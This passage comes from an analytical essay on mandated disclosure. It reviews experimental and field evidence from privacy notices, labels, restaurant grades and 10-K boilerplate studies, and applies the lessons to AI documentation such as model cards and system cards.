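Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested a similar idea on privacy notices, with much less encouraging results. They tried the "best practices" that lawmakers and interest groups had developed to make such notices clearer, as well as a more drastic simplification, a warning box that listed only the practices a consumer would least expect. The abstract of an earlier version, reposted in the blog entry *Privacy Boilerplate* (2015), describes a survey experiment that measured, among other outcomes, people's willingness to disclose personal information. None of the techniques informed respondents or affected their behaviour, according to the conclusion quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), a law firm's summary.

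Ben-Shahar had already argued at length that mandated disclosure fails, so a sceptical reader might suspect that the experiment would confirm what its designers believed. The two researchers shared this worry, and they sent colleagues a draft of the paper before collecting any data, 11 days before presenting the results, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*. That made it harder to change the question or the analysis to suit the findings.

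In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Ben-Shahar (2017) later concluded from this result that simplified privacy disclosures would have no effect on the behaviour of consumers or of the companies that collect their data. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it tested only survey respondents. It cannot rule out that a company would change a practice it would be embarrassed to put in a warning box.

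British evidence is also less negative, though not strongly positive. The UK government commissioned the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that tests policy ideas, to run six online experiments on contract terms and privacy policies. The team's companion guide for businesses, *Improving consumer understanding of contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), lists shorter text, simpler language and summary tables as techniques with mixed evidence, and expandable summaries and emoji as techniques with little or no support.

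### Why the mortgage form improved and the privacy notice did not

A mortgage has a loan amount, an interest rate and a monthly payment. Each is a single number with one correct value, and a borrower who finds it can compare it with the number on another offer. The old forms omitted these numbers, scattered them or made them hard to distinguish from similar ones. Putting them on one page, with totals, solved much of the problem.

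A privacy notice describes many practices, often in general terms, and its reader has no obvious way to add them up. Suppose a notice states that a company may share data with selected partners to improve its services. Shortening that sentence and putting it in a box wouldn't tell the reader who the partners are, what they receive or whether any harm is likely, because the writer left those facts out.

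The experiments also measured different things. The Federal Trade Commission asked people to look up answers, while Ben-Shahar and Chilton also tested whether a notice changed what people did. Someone may understand a privacy notice and carry on because the risk seems small or because every competing service does the same. Ben-Shahar and Chilton found no effect on understanding either, which suggests that indifference is not the whole explanation. But the two experiments differed in both their subject and the outcomes they measured, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed to the results.

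This means that a better template for AI documents should help most with facts such as an error rate on a named test, the number of parameters or the date when data collection ended. A developer can put these in a table, and a buyer can compare them across models. A better template should help less with a field on "responsible data practices" if the law lets the developer answer in a general sentence. The question in that field needs to be narrowed before the layout is improved.

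### Strong and weak supply-chain statements

Readers might do better when one firm plainly reports more than another, as can happen under California's Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010. The law applies to retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and have more than $100 million in annual revenue. They must state on their websites how far, if at all, they check their supply chains for forced labour, audit suppliers, demand certificates from them, hold staff and contractors to account, and train managers. The law review note *The Early Eight and the Future of Consumer Legal Activism* (2018) points out that a company could comply fully by stating that it makes no such efforts.

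In a series of experiments, Chilton and Sarfaty (2017) had a market research firm show statements of this kind to a nationally representative sample. Some statements reported a high level of due diligence (the checks a company makes on its suppliers), and others reported a low level. Respondents consistently rated the low-diligence statements almost as highly as the high-diligence ones.

People may have reacted to the reassuring subject and missed how little the company had done. But they may also have had some reason to discount the strong statements. A company that makes no checks might buy from suppliers who pose no risk, while one that makes many might still depend on forced labour. The law also covers only direct suppliers, and Chilton and Sarfaty call the disclosures weak proxies for human rights outcomes. We cannot tell from the ratings alone whether readers overlooked the difference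 or thought it unimportant.

Either explanation leaves a company with little commercial reason to write a strong statement. In the earlier cost comparison, *B*, the profit a firm loses by answering generically, would be close to zero for consumers like these. An AI safety framework has a similar weakness when it describes a developer's procedures without the results. The experiment did not test professional readers, who may judge such documents better than the general public.

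Consumers respond to some corporate disclosures when someone else shows them the facts. *How Do Consumers Use Firm Disclosure* combined a survey of more than 24,000 US households with a field experiment. The households rarely consulted companies' reports on environmental, social and governance matters and almost never used financial reports when deciding what to buy. In the experiment, randomly chosen households received real facts that companies had disclosed, and positive facts about social and environmental conduct raised their stated intention to buy. Journalists or comparison sites could therefore make a disclosure matter even if few customers open it. This also gives companies a reason to disclose selectively, since they gain when their good news circulates without the bad.

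### Games in which the writer chooses what to reveal

Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the unravelling argument directly by letting participants decide how to disclose, whereas the experiments on forms and statements used fixed text. In their games, a "sender" learns a secret number and a "receiver" guesses it. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses, and senders earn more for high guesses, whatever the true number.

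*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which a sender could reveal a number to a receiver or withhold it. Under the unravelling argument, every sender except one with the lowest number should reveal it. Senders instead revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. This was a sensible strategy, because their expectations of how receivers would react were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld numbers. Immediate feedback after each round moved behaviour substantially towards the unravelling prediction.

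*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) describes a more elaborate game in which senders could not stay silent. They had to report the truth but could choose how hard to make it to read. The main sessions had 294 participants, none older than 25, at a Harvard Business School laboratory. Each session ran for 30 rounds, and participants were randomly assigned to be sender or receiver in each round.

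A round worked as follows:

1. The computer drew a whole number from 1 to 10 and showed it to the sender.
2. The sender chose a report length from 1 to 20. A length of 1 displayed the secret number itself. For longer reports, the computer generated that many positive and negative numbers which added up to the secret number. A secret 3 at length 5 might appear as 7, −4, 2, −9 and 7.
3. The receiver had 60 seconds to study the report and guess.
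4. Both players then learned the secret number, the report length and the guess.

Because senders could not lie or stay silent, a fully sceptical receiver would assume that a long report hid a low number. Senders with anything above the minimum would then keep their reports simple. In practice, senders used five numbers or fewer less than half the time. More than 72% of senders with a secret number of 1 or 2 used at least 15 numbers, and most used all 20, while more than 72% of those with a 9 or 10 used five or fewer. Senders with middling numbers used 15 or more about a third of the time, even in the second half of the session.

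Long reports helped senders because receivers guessed too high, for middling numbers as well as low ones. Feedback did not correct this, although it had helped in the game where senders could stay silent. To explain the errors, Jin and colleagues examined participants' beliefs. About 12.6% of participants overestimated the average number behind complex reports, so they had not understood why senders used them. On a separate test of adding up 20 numbers, 33.8% thought they had done better than they had. A receiver who trusts a hurried total of 7 may overlook that a sender with a 7 would usually have written a shorter report.

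Jin and colleagues then built a statistical model of the guesses. The model did not reproduce the overestimates for middling numbers when it assumed that receivers made arithmetic errors but otherwise reasoned correctly, or when it also included the measured share of naive players. It reproduced them once Jin and colleagues added overconfidence at the level found in the arithmetic test.

A law that punishes only blank fields could therefore push firms to replace silence with long, difficult answers. Readers can learn to distrust silence, but such answers continue to mislead them. The evidence covers only one artificial kind of complexity, so it does not show how often this would happen.

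The game does not cover boilerplate, because a receiver with enough time and a calculator could always find the answer. Games with vague messages are closer to boilerplate. Jin and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Serra-Garcia and others in which senders could name a set of possible values instead of one. Senders with intermediate values sometimes named a set, and receivers failed to draw the correct inferences.

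Many readers now have software that can search and summarise a long, complex system card in seconds, which should make burying a fact on page 150 less effective. The software doesn't help if the card contains only generic text.

### From laboratory players to firms

Jin and colleagues kept their games simple by leaving out legal risk, the cost of disclosure and any uncertainty the sender might have about the facts. An AI developer faces all three. Its lawyers may remove a clear answer even when it is favourable and readers would reward it. They may also insist on including a risk that the sales department would prefer to omit, because leaving it out could make another statement misleading. Participants in the laboratory had no lawyers, and their mistakes cost them only part of a small cash payment.

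Senders in the games could not build a reputation, because players were anonymous and, in a session of 14, had a 7.7% chance of meeting the same partner in consecutive rounds. By contrast, a firm that publishes a document with every model faces some of the same customers, journalists and officials each time, and they can remember an omission that later proved important. But the firm can also copy its previous answers, particularly if nobody objected to them. The games cannot show which effect is stronger.

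The receivers also learned the truth after every round, which few readers of real documents do. A customer may never discover that a model failed a safety test. If receivers kept misjudging complex reports despite 30 rounds of immediate correction, ordinary customers are unlikely to learn faster from their own experience. Expert readers, who can take longer than 60 seconds and run their own tests, may do better.

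### Model cards

Experiments on AI documentation can also change the conditions under which developers write. Before the current legal duties began, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, built DocML, a tool that prompted data scientists to complete a model card while developing the model and emphasized the sections on ethics. A laboratory study found that the tool improved the quality of the documentation.

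Prompts of this kind can help writers who forget or lack guidance. A data scientist who has never considered who might misuse a model may write something useful when prompted. But a reminder won't sway a company that has already considered the question and decided that a specific answer is legally dangerous.

The DocML study examined how participants wrote cards. It did not measure whether reading those cards helped buyers choose more suitable models or officials spot dangerous ones.

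## Field studies of consumer disclosure

People in an experiment read a disclosure because a researcher gives it to them. Outside the laboratory, they can ignore it, and the firm decides what to write in it. Field studies have examined both readers and firms, but the best-known criticism of mandated disclosure relies mostly on evidence about readers.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider, law professors at the universities of Chicago and Michigan, circulated their article in 2010, published it in 2011 and expanded it into a book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, in 2014. Ben-Shahar (2014), a short summary with the same title, repeats the book's opening claim that disclosure rules may be both the most widely used and the least effective kind of regulation in the United States. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure works only if lawmakers, disclosers and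 readers each do several difficult things well, and that this rarely happens.

Lawmakers tend to act on what Ben-Shahar and Schneider call trouble stories, such as a family losing its home to a bad loan. Requiring disclosure costs the government almost nothing and appeals to people who value free markets or personal autonomy. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968 by 92 votes to none. After later trouble stories, lawmakers add items to a form and seldom remove any. Wording the requirement is also hard. Lawmakers who write a fixed text must know in advance what every reader will need. If they set a general standard instead, disclosers have to guess what it covers, and those who fear enforcement include too much.

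Disclosers then have to interpret the duty, collect the information and present it. The article's main example is the Clery Act, which requires about 6,600 US colleges to publish an annual report on campus crime. Colleges count an aggravated assault once for each victim but a robbery once for each incident, so a robbery of five people counts as one crime. They report totals instead of rates, which makes a large campus look more dangerous than a small one. A college that encourages students to report crimes also looks worse than one that doesn't. One expert who audited these reports said she had never found a campus in full compliance. The figures could mislead readers even when a college reported them honestly, and experts suspected some colleges of manipulating theirs.

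Readers have to find the document, understand it and use it to make a decision. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe a fictional man, Chris Consumer, who reads every disclosure he encounters in a day, from the warning on his toaster's cord to the terms of a football broadcast, and has little time for anything else. They call this the accumulation problem, which arises because lawmakers consider one form at a time without considering all the others that readers face. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review, they apply the idea to a mortgage form that scored well in laboratory tests after the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau redesigned it. At a real closing, borrowers receive that form along with about 50 others.

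Much of the supporting evidence comes from medicine. Patients tested immediately after a thorough explanation of their treatment commonly answered only a third to a half of simple questions correctly. Such findings support the claim that people do not read, understand or use the information they receive, but they do not measure the quality of the explanation.

Less evidence supports the narrower claim that disclosers complete the form without conveying anything. The article's clearest example of boilerplate is a hospital unit that used one consent statement for all its procedures. Its other examples mostly concern missing information. In one study of conversations between doctors and patients, only 9% of decisions met the researchers' criteria for a complete discussion. In another, 40% of drug leaflets did not indicate how likely any side effect was, although EU law required leaflets to include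 everything that health professionals were told about adverse effects. A regulator could fix the leaflets by requiring a number for the likelihood of each side effect. The hospital's statement would be harder to fix because it had no blanks left to fill in.

### Software licences and the informed minority

When critics object that hardly anyone reads standard contracts, defenders reply that a seller who cannot tell which buyers read the terms has to offer everyone terms good enough to keep the readers. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde developed this "informed minority" argument for contract terms in 1979, and in their numerical example it was enough for a third of buyers to be informed.

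Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

In an earlier version with a slightly smaller sample, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) counted anyone who kept the licence open for at least one second as a reader. To test whether so few readers could influence a seller, they estimated the cost of adding one term that favours buyers, a promise of maintenance and support. They found that a seller would earn more by losing every reader than by offering the term. This would probably hold even if readers were ten times as common, and perhaps a hundred times.

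Making the document easier to find doesn't seem to help. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many shoppers read it. Shoppers who read it were just as likely to buy the product when the licence's terms were one-sided.

These studies examined contracts that sellers wrote to protect themselves, but did not show that the terms were bad. Bakos and colleagues note that a seller may still offer fair terms to protect its reputation. They also found that shoppers were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, which suggests that people check when they have reason to be suspicious.

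The informed minority argument is also based on the premise that readers influence a seller only through their purchases. But a single journalist, researcher or official who reads an AI developer's system card can cause the developer trouble without buying anything. A very low reading rate among the public is therefore weaker evidence against AI documents than against software licences. Someone with influence still has to read the documents, though, and they have to contain something for that person to find.

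### Bank privacy forms

Bank privacy notices give better evidence about the writers of disclosures, because every bank answers the same questions on a standard form. Before the form existed, Sheng and Cranor (2006) found in *An Evaluation of the Effect of US Financial Privacy Legislation* that large banks and credit card companies complied only minimally with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law that requires the notices. The companies collected a lot of information, shared it widely with their affiliates and used exceptions in the law to share it with third parties without giving customers a choice.

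The table in the 2009 model form made it practical to compare notices in bulk. It lists up to seven reasons for sharing data and whether the customer can limit each one. In a later study of the standard notices, Cranor and others found that many institutions failed to offer a required way to opt out. Some told customers they could not limit a kind of sharing that the law lets them limit. The table's fixed answers exposed errors that a vague paragraph would have hidden.

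Xian, Kumar and colleagues repeated the exercise about ten years later in *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025) and found lower rates of non-compliance with the form itself. They collected privacy documents from the websites of the 2,073 largest US commercial banks between October 2024 and January 2025. They compared each bank's form with its other policies, such as those for its website, its mobile app and California residents.

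About 45% of the banks had more than one policy. Of those, 55.2%, or about a quarter of all the banks in the study, stated on the standard form that they did not share data with third parties for marketing but disclosed such sharing in another document. A smaller number reported sharing on the form and denied it elsewhere. Xian and colleagues also checked the banks' websites and found banks using third-party advertising cookies that they had not disclosed.

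The bank privacy form covers only "nonpublic personal information" connected with financial products. A record of which pages someone visited on the bank's website can fall outside that definition, so the bank may truthfully answer "no" on the form while advertisers track visitors to its website. *Your bank keeping your secrets*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, says the short notice now often gives "an incomplete if not misleading picture".

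So the table largely prevented generic answers, but it still allowed answers that were specific, true and misleading. A customer who sees a plain "no" has little reason to look for a second document. The same could happen with an AI template when a simple question depends on a legal definition most readers don't know. A developer might correctly report that it used no "personal information" under one statute while using data that most people would consider personal.

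### App privacy labels

Apple introduced privacy labels in its App Store in December 2020. App developers complete them by choosing from fixed lists of 32 kinds of data and six purposes, such as analytics or third-party advertising. Apple has stated that it does not verify the answers, but outsiders can test many of them because Apple counts data as collected only if the app sends it over the internet.

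Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Lalaine*, built software that ran iPhone apps automatically, recorded the data they sent, inferred the purpose and compared the result with the label. Of 5,102 apps that they fully tested, 3,423 had at least one mismatch. The errors took three forms, and an app could have more than one:

| Error in the label | Apps |
|---|---|
| Omitted a kind of data that the app collected | 3,281 |
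| Gave a purpose that conflicted with the actual one | 1,628 |
| Gave some of the purposes but not all | 677 |

Xiao and colleagues started with 366,685 apps and chose ones that used sensitive phone functions or whose labels conflicted with their privacy policies. Problems were probably more common in that group, so the 67% mismatch rate does not apply to the App Store as a whole.

Some developers may not have known that their labels were wrong. Apps often contain other companies' code, such as code that measures usage, and the app's developer must disclose what that code collects. Xiao and colleagues examined 18 guides that these companies had written to help developers complete their labels. Nine were incorrect, four were incomplete and one was vague. One company, Flurry, collected precise locations through 76 of the apps, but its guide did not tell developers to declare location data.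 An AI developer that buys a dataset can also unknowingly repeat a supplier's errors if it copies the supplier's description onto a form.

Developers also had a commercial reason to report less. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) summarises earlier research that found that disclosing the collection of sensitive data reduced demand for an app. Very few developers had created labels voluntarily. A 66-week study found signs of under-reporting among developers who had to supply a label when they updated an app. *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2022) found that when developers changed their labels, they tended to report more data collection. They may have been correcting earlier omissions, or their apps may have begun to collect more.

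Attentive customers can therefore make disclosure less accurate when nobody checks it. In the earlier cost comparison, customers who avoid empty forms push a firm towards specific answers, but here customers avoided apps with honest answers, so developers lost customers by telling the truth. The fixed lists kept developers from using boilerplate, but developers could easily tick fewer boxes than they should have.

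### Nutrition labels

Advocates of AI documentation often compare it to the nutrition label, and critics have used the same comparison to show how weakly such labels are enforced. Citing the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, Shen and colleagues write that random samples by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1994 found 48% of products misrepresenting their vitamin A and C content, and that the agency later gave up random checks. The figure is real, but the underlying data are much more favourable to the label as a whole.

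*Food Labeling* (2008), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the fuller results. The FDA tested 300 randomly selected products in 1994 and another 300 in 1996. The 1994 results include a figure of 48% for vitamin A and a separate figure of 48% for vitamin C, which does not mean that 48% of products misstated both.

| Results outside the allowable range | 1994 | 1996 |
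|---|---|---|
| All nutrients tested | 13% | 9% |
| Vitamin A | 48% | 47% |
| Vitamin C | 48% | 12% |
| Iron | 32% | 31% |

Food labels were most accurate on items many shoppers care about. Deseret News' *Most food labels are accurate* (1994) reported 94% accuracy for fat and 93% for calories in the first sample. Vitamin A is difficult to measure, and FDA (1996) attributed part of the disagreement between vitamin A labels and test results to the lack of a standard laboratory method. It described most errors across all nutrients as small.

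A few discrepancies were large. One Klondike ice cream bar was labeled as having 290 calories, but the FDA measured 550, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can Shoppers Judge a Snack by Its Label?* The maker blamed a different interpretation of the serving weight. The sample may also have missed the worst labels. A consumer advocate quoted by Deseret News accepted the result for brand-name foods but warned that shoppers could not trust claims from local bakeries and delis.

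The FDA did stop checking labels at random. GAO found that it had done no random checks since the 1990s and had no plans for more. Officials cited limited resources and other priorities. From 2000 to 2006, inspectors instead tested 1,651 products, often because they had noticed something obviously wrong, such as a candy bar whose label listed no fat or sugar. About 24% were in violation. Because inspectors often picked suspicious products, that figure can't show whether labels in general had become less accurate.

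Routine inspection may have checked even less. In 2006 the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an advocacy group, accused the FDA of exaggerating its work to Congress. According to FoodIngredientsFirst's *CSPI FDA Misleads Congress on Agency Efforts to Halt Deceptive Food Labeling* (2006), the group said that inspectors who had supposedly checked more than 28,000 labels for accuracy had only looked for a nutrition panel. If so, they were enforcing the requirement to disclose without checking whether the disclosures were true.

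The nutrition label still worked fairly well as a source of facts. It must give numbers, the law sets a tolerance for each (for example, a food may contain no more than 20% more fat than its label states), and any laboratory can buy the product and test it. Competitors and consumer groups, as well as the FDA, can therefore expose an inaccurate label. AI test results could have some of these features if outsiders had access to the model and knew how the developer ran the test, but statements about training data could not.

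The label also affected what people bought. Before it became compulsory, makers of low-fat salad dressing typically provided nutrition facts, while makers of high-fat dressing did not. The economist Alan Mathios found that sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly once every bottle had to carry a label (recounted in *TMI?*, Bubb's 2015 review of the 2014 book). Shoppers had evidently not fully inferred from a missing label that a dressing was high in fat. This contradicts the unravelling argument and is a reason to make disclosure compulsory.

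Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that nutrition labelling seems relatively successful, but they question how much credit the law deserves. Tastes were already moving towards low-fat food, and some people who ate less of one fatty food ate more of another. The second objection is about health, so it does not count against the label as a source of information.

Labelling laws can also encourage firms to disclose too much. After US law added sesame to the allergens that food makers must declare, more products listed it as an ingredient. Shen and colleagues explain that makers faced less risk from over-reporting sesame than from failing to declare it. An AI developer required to list a model's risks could likewise list every risk it can think of for every model. Nobody could then accuse it of an omission, but readers would not learn which risks were serious.

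### Restaurant grades and other reported successes

Restaurant hygiene grades became the standard example of disclosure that works. In 1998, Los Angeles began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from a health inspection. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in a 2003 study that food-borne illness fell by 20% after the change. Diners could understand the grade at a glance, and restaurants had a reason to clean their kitchens.

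But Bubb describes a 2012 study in which Daniel Ho found no health benefit from similar restaurant grading schemes in San Diego and New York. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A. In New York, a restaurant's score in one year correlated little with its scores at later inspections, so diners could learn little from the score about the kitchen's condition that evening.

The Los Angeles result later came into doubt as well. When Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it in 2019 with more data and better methods, the effect disappeared. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading had the same decline. Grades may still help in some cities, but the best-known evidence no longer shows that they do.

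San Diego's restaurant grades are a warning for proposals to have an outside body grade AI models. Nearly every restaurant there holds an A from an independent inspector, so the grade is as uninformative as a stock sentence. Using an outside inspector removes the firm's control over the wording, but the grades are useful only if they differ between firms and stay similar across inspections when nothing has changed.

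Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil surveyed a wider range of policies in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, which draws on 18 case studies. They examined the effectiveness of eight in detail and judged six moderately or highly effective. In their account, people act on new information only if it is valuable to them, easy to understand and compatible with how they already make choices. Companies then have to notice the change in their customers' behaviour and respond to it, so a policy can fail at either stage.

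Bubb considers their assessment somewhat too optimistic and doubts that three-quarters of all disclosure laws are effective. The eight cases were not a random sample, so they cannot show how often such laws succeed. They are still evidence against the claim that disclosure inherently fails.

Nutrition labels and hygiene grades, which are among the more promising policies, both give a number or letter that people can compare across products, and both display it where people choose what to eat. Somebody other than the firm can also measure what they describe. Calorie counts on menus share these features. Bubb cites a study of Starbucks in which posting calorie counts cut average calories per purchase by 6%, although customers' knowledge of the counts did not improve significantly. The counts may have worked mainly by reminding people to think about calories.

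Few AI documents meet all these conditions. Benchmark scores are comparable if developers run the tests the same way, but a firm choosing a model will usually see them on the developer's website, beside the results the developer prefers to show. Training-content summaries and safety frameworks contain little that a reader could rank.

### The critics and the replies

Bubb agrees with much of the criticism of long, detailed forms but rejects the book's conclusion that lawmakers should presume against disclosure. He would test each policy and keep those that work. Ben-Shahar and Schneider concluded from the mixed results of restaurant grading that accurate and consistent grades are hard to achieve. Bubb replied that they should have asked what Los Angeles did better than the other two cities. The 2019 reanalysis weakens that reply, since Los Angeles may not have done better, but it doesn't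 weaken his case for testing each policy.

Oren Bar-Gill, a law professor who applies psychology to consumer contracts, favours simple summary figures for consumers and fuller data for the services that advise them. The book's objection to the summary figures is that one number cannot summarise a complicated choice. A borrower who compares mortgages by annual percentage rate still has to decide between a lower rate and a lower monthly payment. The objection also applies to AI models, because a hospital and a game studio worry about different failures and would need different scores.

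*The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, replies that advisers and other intermediaries are better seen as a substitute for mandated disclosure, since they do not need it to do their work. That is reasonable for products that a reviewer can buy and test, but less convincing for AI. A reviewer can test a released model, but depends on the developer's cooperation or a legal requirement to find out which internal safety tests it failed or what data went into it.

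Richard Craswell, another law professor, objected in 2013 to how researchers measure the success of disclosures. Some disclosures are meant to help people choose among existing products, and it makes sense to test whether readers understand them. Others are meant to push sellers to improve their products. A seller might remove an embarrassing ingredient before publishing a label, in which case the law would have worked even if no customer read the label. Reading rates and comprehension tests would not show whether this had happened, so anyone who claims that a disclosure law improved products needs evidence about the products.

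In *Defending Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review, Wharton professor Eric Orts offered counterexamples, including energy-efficiency labels, fuel-economy estimates, greenhouse gas reports, company accounts and tax returns. Orts also accused the book of confusing legally required disclosures with private contract terms. It features a picture of Apple's very long iTunes terms, but private lawyers wrote much of that text to protect the company, and no disclosure law required it.

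Readers may ignore iTunes terms and mandated forms for similar reasons, but companies write them for different purposes. A company writes contract terms to gain legal rights, so it has an incentive to make them precise, whereas it completes a disclosure form to satisfy an official, and vague text is often enough. The software licence studies therefore provide evidence about the readers of AI documents but almost none about the companies that write them.

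Tax returns are an unusual example of consumer disclosure because the reader is a government agency that can demand receipts. That makes them a good comparison for the EU's technical file on general-purpose models, which also goes to an authority with powers to investigate. Tax authorities can check the form against information from employers and banks, and the prospect of an audit gives people a reason to enter real figures. The AI Office would need comparable sources of information to get the same benefit.

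### Which failures an expert reader could cure

The software licence results depend almost entirely on inattention, since the text was available and a lawyer could have understood it. The accumulation of disclosures is also mainly a problem for consumers. A copyright lawyer studying a training-content summary, or an engineer choosing a model for a product, reads only a few documents, as part of a paid job. If AI documents contain specific facts, these readers can use them even when the public does not.

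Expertise helps less with the bank forms. A specialist would know that the form has a narrow scope and would look for the bank's other policies, as Xian and colleagues did. Comparing them would reveal the contradiction, but only someone with access to the bank's systems could learn exactly what data it shares. Lawmakers could remove much of the problem by broadening the question that the form requires banks to answer.

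Disclosers made the errors in app labels and nutrition labels, and experts found these errors only because they could run the app or test the food. If an AI company made a false statement about its model's training data, an outside expert would often have nothing to test and would be little more able to detect the error than a member of the public. A pharmacist reading the drug leaflets that omitted the likelihood of side effects would notice the omission immediately but could not find the missing information in the leaflet.

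Boilerplate falls into this last group. An expert can recognise an empty answer but cannot recover a fact that the writer left out. The consumer studies give little idea of how common such answers are, because none of them measured how much of a notice's wording would be the same for another firm. They measured whether people opened documents, whether answers conflicted and whether labels matched products.

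## Text studies of company filings read by investors

US public companies must file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since December 2005, the SEC has required the report to include a section on risk factors, which describes what makes the company's shares a risky investment. Companies write this section in their own words, and accounting researchers have spent years measuring how much of it is boilerplate.

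Company filings are a closer comparison for AI documents than bank notices or app labels. Professional investors and analysts read them with money at stake. Shareholders can sue over false or misleading statements, and SEC staff review the filings and write to companies about shortcomings. Unlike with model cards, researchers can also test whether investors learned something new from a filing, because new information should change the share price or trading volume.

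### How to measure boilerplate, specificity and similarity

Suppose two companies each depend on one supplier and describe the risk in 19 words:

- **Generic:** We depend on a small number of suppliers, and the loss of any of them could harm our business.
- **Specific:** We buy 80% of our batteries from Halvorsen Cells in Norway under a contract that ends in March 2027.

Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), in *Textual analysis and international financial reporting*, measured boilerplate by looking for phrases that most companies use:

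1. Split every annual report from a country into overlapping four-word phrases, without crossing from one sentence to the next.
2. Flag each sentence that contains a phrase found in at least 60% of that country's reports.
3. Remove the flag if the sentence also contains a phrase found in more than 80% of the country's reports, or in at least 75% of reports from all countries. Such phrases are usually ordinary grammar, such as "as a result of", or wording that regulations require.
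4. Divide the number of words in the flagged sentences by the number of words in the report.

If "could harm our business" appears in 65% of reports, and no other phrase in either statement reaches 60%, the whole generic statement counts as boilerplate. A report made up of these two statements would score 50%. Researchers set the cut-offs by judgement and have chosen different ones, so percentages from different studies are not comparable. A sentence with one stock phrase counts in full even if it contains a useful figure, but Lang and Stice-Lawrence's conclusions did not change when they exempted sentences with informative numbers.

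Specificity is easier to compute. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measures it by counting the names of people, places and organisations, along with percentages, sums of money, dates and times, and dividing the total by the number of words. The specific statement has four such items (80%, Halvorsen Cells, Norway and March 2027), or 21 per 100 words. The generic statement has none. Real risk-factor sections averaged about five per 100 words. Hope and colleagues used software to find the items, and its scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the ratings that accounting students gave to a sample of filings, so the count captures only part of what a human reader means by "specific".

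A third kind of measure compares a filing with the same company's filing from the year before. Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms’ Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, based theirs on cosine similarity, which treats each text as a list of word counts:

similarity = Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²)

Here *aᵢ* is the number of times word *i* appears in last year's text, and *bᵢ* is the number in this year's. The score is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. If the second company changes only "80%" to "95%" the next year, the word "in" appears twice and 17 other words appear once in each version, so each year's squared counts add up to 21. The top of the fraction is 20 because one word has changed, and the score is 20/21, or 0.95. Jaccard similarity, a simpler measure, divides the number of distinct words that appear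 in both texts by the number that appear in either, which gives 17/19, or 0.89. The generic statement would score 1 on both measures if it were reprinted unchanged.

None of these measures tests whether a statement is true, so the specific statement would score just as well if the real share were 40%. Similarity scores also give little weight to a single changed number, even if the company now buys a twentieth of its batteries elsewhere instead of a fifth. Researchers can apply the same measures to AI documents, with the same limitations.

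### The growth of boilerplate

*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) analysed 75,991 annual reports from 10,452 US companies for 1996 to 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. Boilerplate and text carried over from the previous year both roughly tripled, while specificity fell. Text repeated word for word within a report rose from about 800 words to almost 3,300. Changes in companies' size, complexity, debts or losses did not explain these trends.

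Dyer and colleagues then used a topic model, a program that groups words often found together, to sort the text into 150 topics. Three topics accounted for nearly all the growth in length: risk factors, internal financial controls, and fair value (estimates of what assets are worth). Regulators or standard-setters had introduced new requirements on all three during the period.

The new risk-factor text came disproportionately from companies with less risk to report. Dyer and colleagues compared the fifth of companies with the most volatile share prices to the fifth with the least volatile. The volatile companies had already written a good deal about risk before the SEC required it, and the rule changed their reports relatively little. The stable companies added a lot of text, with more boilerplate and fewer figures. Some of this boilerplate may therefore be an honest answer from companies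 with little risk to describe. A developer of a small translation model might likewise have nothing specific to report if it were required to discuss the risk of biological weapons.

Fair value disclosures were different. Companies with many intangible assets, for which fair value estimates matter most, expanded these disclosures by more than twice as much as companies with few. Dyer and colleagues suggest that companies had more freedom here to adjust what they disclosed to how much the topic mattered.

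Outside the United States, boilerplate in annual reports rose in the first half of the period from 1998 to 2011 and then declined. Lang and Stice-Lawrence found this pattern in English-language reports from more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries. Many of these countries made International Financial Reporting Standards compulsory in 2005. Companies that had to adopt the standards then wrote longer reports with less boilerplate, compared with companies that did not adopt them. The standards' detailed rules on subjects such as leases, pensions and share-based pay may have made stock sentences harder to use.

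Companies with less boilerplate also tended to have more analysts following them, more institutional owners and shares that were easier to trade. Companies whose reports became more generic and harder to read when the standards took effect gained little or nothing here. Lang and Stice-Lawrence are cautious about cause and effect, because a company that wants to attract investors may improve its report and much else at the same time.

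Companies also write boilerplate in documents that no law requires. *Informing or Obfuscating Stakeholders* (2020) examines integrated reports, which combine financial results with information on governance and sustainability. Voluntary reports were longer, more complex and more generic.

### Whether investors learn anything from risk factors

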